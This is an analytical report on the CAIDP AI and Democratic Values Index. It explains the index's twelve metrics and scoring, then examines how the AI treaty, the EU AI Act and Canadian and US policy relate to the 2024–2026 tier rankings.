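# The CAIDP AI and Democratic Values Index: the 2024 and 2025 editions

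## What the index measures and how a country is scored

The AI and Democratic Values Index is a yearly report that rates countries on their policies for artificial intelligence. Its publisher, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), is a non-profit research and advocacy group in Washington. For each country, CAIDP's researchers write a narrative report and answer twelve questions with yes, partly or no. The questions concern human rights, public participation, oversight of AI and support for international agreements. The answers add up to a score out of 12, which determines the country's tier. Tier I is the highest.

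A country can be very good at AI and still score badly, as China did in the first edition, with 5.0 out of 12. The summary of the third edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023), explains that CAIDP leaves out patents, publications, investment and employment, which it treats as measures of the AI economy. A commentary in Herald Business (2026) adds AI model performance and chip production to the list of omissions. The original method also excluded the conduct of private companies. CAIDP reasoned that companies have to obey the law, so it judged the law instead.

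### Who publishes the index, and why it began

Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who had led the Electronic Privacy Information Center, launched CAIDP in the summer of 2020 with Tuan Nguyen of the Michael Dukakis Institute in Boston. CAIDP began as a project of the institute, later became a separate organisation, and obtained US charitable status in December 2021. Its donors include Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network and a number of individuals.

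CAIDP also campaigns, and its stated goals include support for two legal frameworks that bear on the ratings. These are the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, and the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 and is the first legally binding international agreement on AI. Karine Caunes, who edited the April 2024 edition of the index, was also CAIDP's lead negotiator in the committee that drafted the treaty, according to her CAIDP staff profile, *Karine Caunes*.

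The idea for the index is older than CAIDP. In the preface to the first edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), Rotenberg traced it to *Privacy and Human Rights*, a survey of privacy laws that a few advocates had started almost thirty years before. They took a single question from the US State Department's annual human rights reports, added their own, and handed out a stapled report of a couple of dozen pages at conferences. By 2006 the survey had more than 1,100 pages and 6,000 footnotes, and the printer could not bind it in one volume. Ratings and rankings were gradually added to the country reports.

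Rotenberg wanted to do the same for AI, with particular attention to the difference between what governments say and what they do. More than fifty governments had by then endorsed one prominent set of AI principles, but it was much harder to establish whether they had acted on them. "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much," he wrote. The scoring system distinguishes throughout between endorsement, which is a government's formal support for a set of principles, and implementation, which is putting them into practice.

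Volunteers wrote the first edition in a few months. They presented draft country reports to one another at weekly meetings and sent the text to outside reviewers. CAIDP has since moved the work into its AI policy clinics, where participants research the country reports as they train in AI policy. According to CAIDP's *Fall 2024 Research Group* (2024), teaching fellows run the clinic, team leaders coordinate the groups, and a research group does the research and writing. CAIDP credits almost 200 participants for the April 2023 edition, more than 500 for April 2024 and more than 1,000 for April 2025. The 2025 volume, edited by the historian April Yoder, has almost 1,500 pages.

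The researchers work from public material. In 2020 they searched online for official documents, then looked to news reports, think tanks and advocacy groups for evidence of what had happened in practice. They preferred English texts and sometimes relied on machine translation. CAIDP conceded that a country's policies could be harder to evaluate when there was no English version.

### Editions and labels

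| Published | CAIDP's label | Year covered | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | AI Social Contract Index 2020 | 2020 | 30 |
| 21 February 2022 | 2021 | 2021 | 50 |
| 10 April 2023 | 2022 | 2022 | 75 |
| 4 April 2024 | AIDV-2023 | 2023 | 80 |
| 3 April 2025 | AIDV 2025, or CAIDP Index 2025 | 2024 | 80 |
| April 2026 | CAIDP AI Index 2026 | 2025 | 90 |

The first thirty countries were the 25 largest economies and five others that CAIDP considered influential: Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore.

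An edition's publication date is a safer guide than its label. CAIDP used to label each edition by the year it covered. The second edition, for example, is labelled 2021, but World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022) dates its release to February 2022. CAIDP switched to the year of publication with *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), so no edition is labelled 2024. People did not follow the old system consistently. The summary of the third edition has 2022 in its title and "The 2023 Edition" as a heading, and a UNESCO official's endorsement of the April 2024 edition calls it the "2024 Report". CAIDP's more recent histories even place the first edition in 2021, although its title page and preface are dated 2020.

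### The twelve metrics

CAIDP calls its twelve questions metrics. Several of them refer to international documents:

- The OECD AI Principles are a 2019 standard for trustworthy AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the G20 took them as the basis for its own principles the same year, as OECD (2024) recounts.
- The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the United Nations' 1948 statement of fundamental rights.
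- The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is a global ethical standard that the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation adopted in 2021.
- The Global Privacy Assembly resolutions are joint statements on AI and privacy by a body that brings together data protection authorities from over 80 countries, according to CNIL's *45th Global Privacy Assembly* (2023).

The 2020 edition explains how researchers should score each question. Rotenberg's lecture *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (2026) gives the later form of the list, describing each of the twelve metrics in a few words. The April 2024 and April 2025 editions were published between these two sources. The table shortens the questions.

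| No. | Question in 2020 | What it tests | Metric in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the country endorsed the OECD AI Principles? | Endorsement | Same |
| 2 | Is it implementing them? | Implementation | Same |
| 3 | Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Endorsement | Same |
| 4 | Is it implementing the Declaration? | Implementation | Same |
| 5 | Can the public take a meaningful part in making AI policy? | Implementation | Same |
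| 6 | Are AI policy documents readily available? | Implementation | Same |
| 7 | Does an independent body oversee AI? | Implementation | Same |
| 8 | Does national AI policy include fairness, accountability, transparency, the rule of law and fundamental rights? | Endorsement | Listed as public participation |
| 9 | Does the law give people a right to algorithmic transparency? | Implementation, in law | Same |
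| 10 | Has the country supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | Endorsement | Endorsement of the AI treaty |
| 11 | Has it supported the Social Contract for AI? | Endorsement | Implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation |
| 12 | Did its data protection agency sponsor the Global Privacy Assembly's AI resolutions? | Endorsement | Endorsement of AI privacy guidance |

CAIDP pairs endorsement with implementation only for the OECD Principles and the Universal Declaration. The other labels in the table are based on what earns a country a mark, and some are debatable. Algorithmic transparency here means a person's right to see the logic, factors and data behind a decision about them. In 2020 CAIDP gave a yes to any country under the EU's data protection regulation or the Council of Europe's modernised privacy convention, since both contain such a right. The metric therefore requires a right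 in law, which is more than a declaration of support, but CAIDP left for a later review whether people could actually use that right.

Questions 5 to 7 depend more on the researchers' judgment. They chose between "yes" and "partly" based on the quality of the opportunity to take part or the breadth of the oversight. CAIDP named model countries to guide the scoring: Switzerland for public engagement, Germany for an online map of AI developments by region, and France for having both a data protection authority and a Defender of Rights.

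Rotenberg's 2026 list has public participation as both the fifth and the eighth metric, while the 2020 list has the goals of national policy as the eighth. The repetition is probably a slip in the slide, because otherwise CAIDP would be counting participation twice.

In 2020, questions 10 and 11 were based on two civil society documents that governments had no formal way to endorse. The Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) proposed prohibitions on practices such as the scoring of citizens. The Social Contract for AI set out the aspirations of the Boston Global Forum, which had close ties to CAIDP's first host organisation. Official instruments have since replaced both documents in the index, so it is now possible to check whether a country has endorsed them.

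CAIDP added UNESCO's Recommendation to the scoring in stages. The second edition included a question about support for it. The April 2023 edition shifted the focus to implementation, and CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2024) announced a more detailed assessment. One kind of evidence is the UNESCO readiness assessment, in which a country examines its legal, social, economic and technical preparedness to apply the Recommendation. Yoder and Randolph (2025), in *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, count completing it as progress in implementation. That is fairly generous, since a country can complete the assessment and find that it has few safeguards.

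CAIDP has also kept adding resolutions to the privacy metric. The 2020 edition covered resolutions on AI ethics (2018) and accountability (2020). The April 2023 edition added one on facial recognition, and the April 2024 edition added the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Generative AI Systems* (2023).

### Marks, totals and tiers

A yes is worth 1 point, a partly 0.5 and a no nothing. In 2020 researchers could also answer "unclear", which counted as zero until better evidence turned up. All twelve metrics have equal weight, and the total is their plain sum:

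score = (number of yes answers) + 0.5 × (number of partly answers)

The second edition added up scores in the same way. Kim's *South Korea, the Country That Best Harmonizes Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* reported that Korea received ten full marks and two partial ones, for a total of 11. An interactive map for the April 2024 edition, CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, again has twelve metrics, each answered yes, partially or no.

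Because the metrics are weighted equally, a country gets as much credit for endorsing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which almost every government has done, as for setting up an independent body to oversee AI. In 2020, 29 of the 30 countries got the full point for the Declaration and Saudi Arabia got half, so the metric barely distinguished them.

CAIDP did not fix the tier boundaries in advance. It looked at how the 2020 totals were spread and grouped countries so that Tier III held the middle of the distribution. The published ranking came out like this:

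| Tier | Range of scores in 2020 | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| I | 10.5 | 1 |
| II | 8.5 to 9.5 | 9 |
| III | 6.0 to 7.5 | 11 |
| IV | 5.0 to 5.5 | 6 |
| V | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3 |

These are the scores countries received, and they should not be read as thresholds for later editions, because under a method like this a country's tier depends partly on how other countries scored. The gap between tiers can also be small. Singapore, at 6.0, was in Tier III and Taiwan, at 5.5, was in Tier IV. Changing one of Singapore's answers from partly to no would have given them the same score.

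In his 2026 lecture, Rotenberg said that countries which exclude civil society from AI policy cannot reach Tier I, but the point total alone does not rule them out. A country that got a no for public participation and a yes for everything else would have 11 points, the total that put Korea in the top tier in the second edition. Either CAIDP applies a further condition, or Rotenberg meant that such countries lose points elsewhere too.

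Some printed scores in the 2020 grid do not match the sum of the country's answers. Italy's answers add up to 9.5, but its printed score is 9.0. Russia's add up to 6.0, which would have placed it in Tier III, but its printed score is 5.0.

### A worked example: Japan in 2020

Japan's answers in the 2020 edition show how a score builds up.

| Metric | Answer | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
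| 1. OECD Principles endorsed | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2. OECD Principles implemented | Partly | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3. Universal Declaration endorsed | Yes | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 4. Universal Declaration implemented | Yes | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Public participation | Yes | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 6. Documents available | Yes | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| 7. Independent oversight | Partly | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 8. Goals in national policy | Yes | 1.0 | 7.0 |
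| 9. Algorithmic transparency | Partly | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 10. Universal Guidelines for AI | Partly | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 11. Social Contract for AI | Partly | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 12. Privacy resolutions sponsored | No | 0.0 | 8.5 |

Six yes answers and five partly answers make 8.5, which put Japan in Tier II, level with Australia, Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Japan scored 8.5, two points below the highest score possible that year. The maximum was 10.5, which Germany received, because CAIDP gave no country a yes on three questions. It judged that no country had fully implemented the OECD Principles, and governments could not formally endorse the texts in questions 10 and 11. Japan lost one point because its data protection agency had sponsored neither privacy resolution, and half a point each on oversight and algorithmic transparency.

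### Two scoring rules from April 2023

In the third edition of the index, CAIDP changed how it scores human rights and the OECD Principles. The human rights score, metric 4, now depends on Freedom House, an American organisation whose ratings of Free, Partly Free and Not Free correspond to yes, partly and no. In 2020 researchers had drawn on Freedom House, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International without a fixed conversion, and the results were lenient. None of the thirty countries received a no. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia got half a point, the same as Mexico, and Rwanda got a full point.

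CAIDP presented the change as a way to make scores more consistent, and it does remove a good deal of discretion. But the metric also now measures general political freedom, so a government could rewrite its entire AI policy without changing its mark on this metric, unless Freedom House reclassified the country.

Under the second rule, CAIDP gave Canada, France, Japan and Korea top marks for implementing the OECD Principles because, it said, they had been central to developing and implementing the framework. This partly rewards diplomacy. Helping to write principles is some evidence of commitment, but it does not show that a country's own agencies and companies follow them, which the metric is supposed to test. The rule would have raised Japan's 2020 total from 8.5 to 9.0, a small change but as large as the gap between Tier III and Tier IV.

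Both rules probably still applied in April 2024 and April 2025, since the edition histories CAIDP published in those years list changes to the UNESCO and privacy metrics but mention no change to either rule. A restatement of the rules would be stronger evidence, particularly for the OECD marks, which CAIDP had introduced as an award to four named countries.

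## The AI treaty, the EU AI Act and the rankings of 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 the Center for AI and Digital Policy put Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia, Slovenia and the Netherlands at the top of its ranking of 80 countries. Yoder and Randolph's list of leaders for the April 2025 edition added the United Kingdom and dropped Colombia and Slovenia. Between the two editions, the AI treaty opened for signature and the EU AI Act became law. It is hard to confirm that either changed the ranking, and they probably don't explain why Slovenia left the top group.

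The table lists the leading countries in four editions and the date each signed the treaty. The dates come from the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* in the Dutch government's treaty database.

| Country | April 2023 | April 2024 | April 2025 | April 2026 | Signed the AI treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 February 2025 |
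| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 11 February 2025 |
| Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colombia | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Netherlands | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through the EU, 5 September 2024 |
| Slovenia | No | Yes | No | No | Through the EU, 5 September 2024 |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes | Yes | 5 September 2024 |
| Norway | No | No | No | Yes | 5 September 2024 |
| Switzerland | No | No | No | Yes | 27 March 2025 |

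For the first three editions, a yes means that CAIDP named the country among the leaders. For April 2026, it means that CAIDP placed the country in Tier I. The lists of leaders don't include scores, so a country that dropped off a list may have lost only half a point, or kept the same score while others gained.

The top of the ranking also changed before either law existed. Germany was the only country in Tier I in 2020. Kim reported that the second edition placed Canada, Germany, Italy and Korea in Tier I, and Japan, France and the United Kingdom in Tier II. By April 2023, the Center for AI and Digital Policy named Japan and Colombia among the leaders, but not Germany or Italy.

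### When the treaty became a metric

CAIDP could not have scored signatures in the April 2024 edition, because the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. In that edition's highlights, CAIDP described the treaty as nearly complete but still controversial. By May 2026, the treaty had replaced the Universal Guidelines for AI as metric 10 in the list Rotenberg gave.

It is unclear whether the April 2025 edition still had a metric for the Universal Guidelines or had already replaced it with one for the treaty. Yoder, who edited that edition, and Randolph name three frameworks that figured prominently in its evaluations: the Universal Guidelines, the OECD AI Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation. They discuss the treaty at length but leave it out of that list, which suggests that the replacement came a year later. But they offered the three as examples, so it could have come earlier.

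It is also unclear how much credit a signature earns. No country had ratified the treaty when the April 2026 edition came out, so no country could have earned a yes if CAIDP required ratification. CAIDP did set a standard that no country met in 2020, for implementing the OECD Principles. But metric 10 concerns endorsement, and the commentary in Herald Business gives Japan's signature as one significant reason it stayed in Tier I in 2026. A signature therefore seems to earn credit, most likely the full point, though CAIDP may instead give half a point for signing and reserve the other half for ratification.

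One point is a lot to give a country for signing the treaty, since a country that has only signed does not yet have to meet any of its requirements. Those requirements are demanding and, according to the Council of Europe, include repeated assessments of the risks to human rights, a way for people to complain to an authority, and notice to anyone who is dealing with an AI system rather than a person. A country that met them all would probably also gain points for oversight and algorithmic transparency, which CAIDP scores separately.

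Countries with the same mark can also have made quite different promises. The treaty lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly, Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely on the AI Act. The treaty does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

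### Fifteen signatures, 41 countries

Yoder and Randolph put the number of signatories at 41 in May 2025. The treaty had only fifteen signatures at the time: fourteen from individual states and one from the EU. CAIDP reached 41 by counting the EU's signature as 27, one for each member state. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*, used the same method when he counted 37 signatories in January 2025, and he mentioned that the EU's signature stood for 27 states. The dates in the Dutch government's treaty database reproduce every total that CAIDP's staff have given:

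| Date | States that had signed | Adding 27 EU members | CAIDP's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10 | 37 | 37 |
| April 2025 | 14 | 41 | 41 |
| April 2026 | 18 | 45 | 45 |
| October 2026 | 20 | 47 | None |

Switzerland became the fourteenth state to sign the treaty a week before the April 2025 edition came out. Rotenberg gave the figure as 45 in a lecture on 11 May 2026, but North Macedonia had raised it to 46 three days earlier.

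Counting each EU member separately is a defensible way to measure how much territory the treaty would cover, because the EU declared when it ratified that the treaty applies, within the EU's own competence, wherever the EU's founding treaties do. It is a weaker measure of what governments have decided for themselves, since none of the 27 members has signed in its own name.

It is less clear whether each member state also gets the point on metric 10. In his 2026 lecture, Rotenberg named the treaty as a strength of every Tier I country except the Netherlands, the only EU member of the six. He may have thought other Dutch strengths were more worth mentioning, since elsewhere in the lecture he included the EU's member states among the signatories. CAIDP could have counted a country in the total without giving it the point, though that would be odd.

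The treaty was not in force in May 2025, although Yoder and Randolph wrote that month that it "went into force". It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and at that point it had none. In November 2025 the EU was still working through its internal procedures for ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026. A few weeks later Bergamini (2026), in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, a report to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, was still urging governments to ratify so that the treaty could enter into force.

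As of October 2026, only the EU had ratified the AI treaty. The treaty needs at least four more ratifications before it binds anyone. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three of those must come from member states.

### Britain's rise, and the exit of Colombia and Slovenia

If CAIDP did score the treaty in April 2025, Britain fits the theory rather well. Rotenberg's lecture credits Britain with setting up an AI Safety Institute, hosting a global summit on AI safety and signing the treaty. Only the signature was new in 2024. Britain held the summit and set up the institute in November 2023, within the year that the April 2024 edition covered, and it was not among the leaders in that edition.

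Colombia also fits, since it has not signed the treaty. It was among the leaders in the two previous editions, so scoring nothing on a new metric could have removed it from that group.

The treaty does not explain why Slovenia dropped out of the leaders in April 2025 while the Netherlands stayed, unless CAIDP scored them differently for the same EU signature, which covers both countries equally. Korea also fits the theory poorly because, like Colombia, it had not signed, yet it remained a leader. Korea may have had enough points to stay a leader without signing, while Colombia did not, but this cannot be determined from the lists of leaders. Norway signed on the same day as Britain but did not become a leader until 2026.

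The treaty may have helped Britain and hurt Colombia, but it almost certainly did not displace Slovenia. Checking this further would require comparing each country's twelve marks in April 2024 with its marks in April 2025. If only metric 10 changed, that would confirm the theory for Britain or Colombia, while a change on public participation or oversight would point to something the government had done at home.

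The treaty metric may also be unfair to some countries. Rotenberg says that any country may sign and ratify, and CAIDP has urged Korea to do so. But all five signatories from outside Europe (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) helped draft the text, and neither Korea nor Colombia did. Bergamini's report asks member and observer states of the Council of Europe to sign and ratify, but asks other states to request to accede. If Korea and Colombia have to wait for others to admit them, CAIDP is scoring them on something they only partly control.

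### The EU AI Act

None of the twelve metrics mentions the EU AI Act, so a country earns no points simply for being subject to it. The Act could still raise a score indirectly, most likely through metric 7, on independent oversight, because each member state has to name authorities to supervise and enforce the Act. It could also help with metric 2, on implementing the OECD Principles, since binding rules on AI are good evidence that a government has done more than endorse the principles. France had less to gain on metric 2 because the Center for AI and Digital Policy had already given it top marks in April 2023.

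Most EU countries probably had nothing left to gain on algorithmic transparency, which looks like a natural third candidate, because the EU's data protection regulation was already enough for a yes in 2020. The Act could raise their marks only if CAIDP has since become stricter.

The April 2025 edition covers 2024, and the EU AI Act entered into force in August of that year. Yoder and Randolph described member states as still aligning their national rules and naming authorities, with enforcement due to begin in August 2025. In November 2025, Italy told the Council of Europe's AI committee that it was setting up its governance framework for a deadline of 2 August 2026. Any credit CAIDP gave for the Act in April 2025 would therefore have been for passing the law and preparing to apply it.

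There is no sign at the top of the ranking that the Act raised any country's position. CAIDP named two EU members among the leaders in April 2024 and one in April 2025. In April 2026 the Netherlands was again the only EU member in Tier I, with France and Germany in Tier II. These results don't show whether the Act helped countries further down, where a newly appointed regulator could have changed a "partly" to a "yes" unnoticed. Because the Act applies to all 27 members, it is a poor explanation for differences between them, but governments can differ in how quickly they implement it. Rotenberg puts implementation of the Act first among the strengths of the Netherlands.

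Korea's National Assembly also passed a broad AI law in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires human rights impact assessments for high-impact systems and sets transparency duties for the output of generative AI. Korea then dropped to Tier II in the edition published three months later. According to Herald Business, CAIDP values the law but still looks at whether algorithmic transparency, a way to contest decisions and independent oversight exist in practice. CAIDP would presumably apply the same test to an EU member whose authority for enforcing the AI Act was understaffed.

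### Progress outside Europe and North America

Yoder and Randolph write that 64% of the countries with meaningful AI policies are in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. This figure is easy to misread as the share of all countries, or of countries in those regions, that have meaningful AI policies.

They do not define "meaningful", and the word may add little. The April 2025 edition covers 80 countries, and 51 of 80 is 63.75%, which rounds to 64%. The figure may just describe where the countries in the index are, in which case it mostly reflects which countries CAIDP chose to include. Other fractions also round to 64%, so this is only a suspicion. Even at face value, the figure is less impressive than it sounds, because those regions contain roughly three-quarters of UN members.

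The UNESCO readiness assessments are better evidence of activity. By the time of the April 2025 edition thirteen countries had completed one:

- **Africa:** Gabon, Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal and South Africa
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Brazil, Chile, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay
- **Middle East and North Africa:** Morocco and Saudi Arabia
- **Asia:** Indonesia

Cuba and the Netherlands followed within a month. The Netherlands was the only European country among the fifteen, and it finished its assessment too late to affect its place in the April 2025 ranking.

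None of the thirteen was among that edition's leaders. This is not surprising, since an assessment affects only one of the twelve metrics, and several of these governments lose points on others. Saudi Arabia, for example, should get a no for human rights, however thorough its assessment was, because Freedom House rates it Not Free. When Yoder and Randolph say that countries in these regions have "progressed more", they mean improvement, and a country can improve a lot and still rank in the middle. In his lecture of May 2026, Rotenberg still placed many Latin American and African countries in Tier III. India, which Kim had reported in Tier III in the second edition, was in Tier IV.

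The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024 that deals with risks to the environment as well as to people. Neither the 2020 nor the 2026 list of metrics includes environmental impact, such as data centres' use of water and electricity, so it is very unlikely that CAIDP scored it separately in April 2025. Environmental policy could still affect a country's score slightly through metric 11, because the UNESCO Recommendation has a chapter on the environment, but it would be one of many topics covered by a single mark.

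### The top tier of April 2026

The next edition put six countries in Tier I: Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Norway and Switzerland joined the tier, and Korea dropped to Tier II. This was Korea's first fall from Tier I. Korea had also been in Tier II in 2020, although Herald Business calls this its first time there.

These changes match the list of treaty signatories much better than those of April 2025 did. Both newcomers had signed the treaty and the country that left had not, as one would expect if CAIDP first scored the treaty in this edition. Japan, which had signed, kept its place even though its 2025 AI law is deliberately light and carries no hard sanctions, while Korea's is one of the most comprehensive in the world.

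Signing the treaty did not guarantee a place in Tier I. CAIDP counted 45 countries that backed the treaty, and 39 of them were not in Tier I.

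## Canada and the United States: two ratings compared with policy

Neither Canada nor the United States has a general law on AI. CAIDP has named Canada among the leaders in every edition since April 2023, but it put the United States in Tier III in April 2026. A country can score well on nearly all of the twelve metrics without passing an AI law, so most of the difference in ratings probably comes from privacy law, rules for government agencies and international commitments.

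### How Canada leads without an AI law

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The Act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. C-27 was still before a House of Commons committee on 6 January 2025, when the Governor General prorogued Parliament. This ended the session, so the bill lapsed.

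CAIDP's staff have given conflicting accounts of what happened to the Act, which failed in early January 2025. Yoder and Randolph wrote that it failed in 2024. In his lecture of May 2026, Rotenberg also said it failed in 2024, but elsewhere in the lecture he described it as in progress, counted it among the reasons for Canada's rating and recommended that Canada "finalize and enact" it. According to Legal 500, a legal directory, the government now plans several narrower bills, on subjects such as privacy and online safety, instead of a single AI law.

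If CAIDP gave Canada credit for the Act in April 2026, that was a mistake, but Canada had other strengths:

- Canada has a federal privacy law for companies, known as PIPEDA. The Privacy Commissioner, who oversees it, has investigated OpenAI and the facial recognition company Clearview AI.
- The Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for federal agencies. They must assess the impact of an automated system before they use it, tell people about it and explain its decisions. A human must make the final decision where the effects on people are most serious.
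- Canada signed the AI treaty in February 2025 and takes part in the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

Rotenberg also mentions Canada's civil society groups and its national AI strategy. Canada launched that strategy in 2017 and was the first country to have one, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

These strengths cover much of the scoring. The commissioner's work counts towards independent oversight, the directive counts towards algorithmic transparency, and the signature counts towards the treaty metric. Canada also gets a full point for human rights because Freedom House rates it Free. In April 2023, CAIDP gave it top marks for implementing the OECD AI Principles.

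Canada's case is weaker on algorithmic transparency, because the directive applies only to the federal government. A bank that uses an algorithm to reject a loan application does not have to follow the directive, and PIPEDA contains no explicit right to an explanation of an automated decision. The part of C-27 that proposed a new privacy law for companies would have created that right, so its failure may have lowered Canada's score more than the failure of the AI part.

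Passing the AI part might not have earned Canada a full point for oversight either. That part would have let the minister appoint an AI and Data Commissioner from the minister's own department, and such an official would hardly be independent. Rotenberg's advice that Canada "ensure independent oversight of AI systems" suggests that CAIDP already finds independent oversight lacking there.

Canada has a better claim to the point for public participation. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports more than 11,000 submissions to the national consultation and advice from a task force of 28 experts. The consultation took place in October 2025, within the year that the April 2026 edition covers, although the strategy came out later. The submissions show that people had a chance to take part, but CAIDP asks whether the opportunity was meaningful, which depends on what the government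 did with the answers.

The index would also not reflect a sharp rise in privacy problems. Legal 500 reports that complaints under PIPEDA rose by 109% in the year covered by the commissioner's 2025–2026 report, and that organisations reported nearly 700 data breaches affecting more than 20 million Canadians. The rise in complaints isn't necessarily a sign of failure, since it can mean that people know their rights better. But a country gets the same mark for having a privacy regulator whether or not the regulator keeps up with its work.

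### What the United States did between 2023 and 2026

CAIDP criticized the United States well before Donald Trump returned to office. In a letter to a federal advisory committee, CAIDP (2023) quoted its own country report, which found no unified national AI policy, no legal framework for AI safeguards and no federal privacy agency. CAIDP also complained in the letter that the White House budget office was very late in writing the rules on federal agencies' use of AI that Congress had called for in 2020.

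The Biden administration then dealt with some of these complaints, mostly through executive action. The table lists the main policy changes. The last column is inferred from the wording of the metrics, since Rotenberg did not say which US marks had changed.

| Date | Change in US policy | First edition covering that year | Metrics it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | April 2024 | OECD implementation, goals in national policy |
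| 28 March 2024 | The budget office issues rules for federal agencies | April 2025 | OECD implementation, algorithmic transparency |
| 5 September 2024 | The United States signs the AI treaty | April 2025 | The AI treaty, if CAIDP already scored it |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the Biden order | April 2026 | OECD implementation, goals in national policy |
| 3 April 2025 | The budget office replaces the rules for agencies | April 2026 | OECD implementation, algorithmic transparency |
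| July 2025 | The government announces that it will leave UNESCO | April 2026 | UNESCO implementation |
| 7 January 2026 | President Trump orders withdrawal from 66 international organisations | The next edition | Unclear |

Biden's order required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. It also required the budget office to write the rules for agencies. The Center for AI and Digital Policy listed those rules among the highlights of 2023 in its April 2024 edition, but the budget office published only a draft in 2023 and released the final version a week before the edition came out.

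CAIDP's announcements of the April 2024 and April 2025 editions give no tier or score for the United States. It was probably in Tier II in April 2025, because CAIDP did not name it among the leaders then and Rotenberg called its place in Tier III in April 2026 a significant downgrade. Its tier in April 2024 is harder to infer. Rotenberg gave no score for April 2026 either, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

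### Why the downgrade came in April 2026

The April 2025 edition came out ten weeks after Trump revoked the Biden order, but it covers 2024, when the order was still in force. Its rating of the United States therefore reflects policies that the new administration was already dismantling that spring. Improvements in a government's policy are also slow to show up in its rating.

However, CAIDP did not stick strictly to the calendar year. Its announcement of the April 2025 edition listed the treaty's 41 signatories as a development of 2024, although several of them had signed in 2025. If CAIDP could add a signature from late March, it could also have mentioned an order that Trump revoked in January. It is less clear that the revocation would have changed a mark, since judging its effect takes more research than adding a name to a list.

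By April 2026 CAIDP could assess a full year of the new policy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes another January 2025 order, which aimed to strengthen US dominance in AI and remove regulatory barriers. Rotenberg's reasons for the downgrade include the loss of the Biden order, the retreat from international commitments and a rollback of transparency and accountability requirements.

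The rollback was partial. The April 2025 agency rules replaced Biden's but still require impact assessments for high-impact uses of AI and a way for people to appeal. The withdrawal from 66 organisations came a week after the end of the year covered by the April 2026 edition. It did not include the OECD, so the United States still formally supports the OECD AI Principles.

The United States could keep most of its points for endorsement. It endorsed the OECD Principles during Trump's first term and has never withdrawn its signature from the AI treaty. Rotenberg says the administration has stopped engaging with the treaty, but he still counts the United States among the 45 signatories. Unless CAIDP makes an exception, a government can stop engaging with an agreement and still keep the point for endorsing it.

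The lost points therefore probably came from implementation and from the goals of national policy. The United States could have lost half a point each on OECD implementation, policy goals, algorithmic transparency and UNESCO implementation, for a total of two points. In 2020 the lowest score in Tier II was one point above the highest in Tier III, so losing two points could have been enough to move the country from Tier II to Tier III if the tiers were still spaced that way.

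### Whether state laws should count

Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, a report for the news service MLex, suggested that state lawmaking may have supported the United States' place in the middle of the ranking. This is plausible because states were passing AI laws at a record rate while the federal government was deregulating. Twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws by March 2026, according to O'Melveny's *2026 Data Security and Privacy Compliance Checklist* (2026).

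CAIDP's April 2023 edition named California's privacy act alongside the EU's data protection regulation as a law with explicit provisions on AI. But Rotenberg describes the index as relying on "objective, verifiable actions by national governments", and state laws don't fit that description.

The best argument for counting state laws is that they protect people. California has more inhabitants than many of the countries in the index, and the rights its legislature creates are as real as those created by a national one. Excluding state laws would also penalise federations, where the constitution may give the power to legislate on a subject to the states or provinces.

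However, a state law protects people only in that state, and counting it can give the federal government credit for a law it opposes. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so it would be perverse for those laws to improve the rating of his administration's AI policy.

A sensible compromise would be to count state laws where CAIDP asks what rights people have, as it does for algorithmic transparency, but not where it asks about the goals of national policy. A right that covers only part of the population should earn a "partly". The same rule would help Canada, because people in Quebec have had a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions since 2023.

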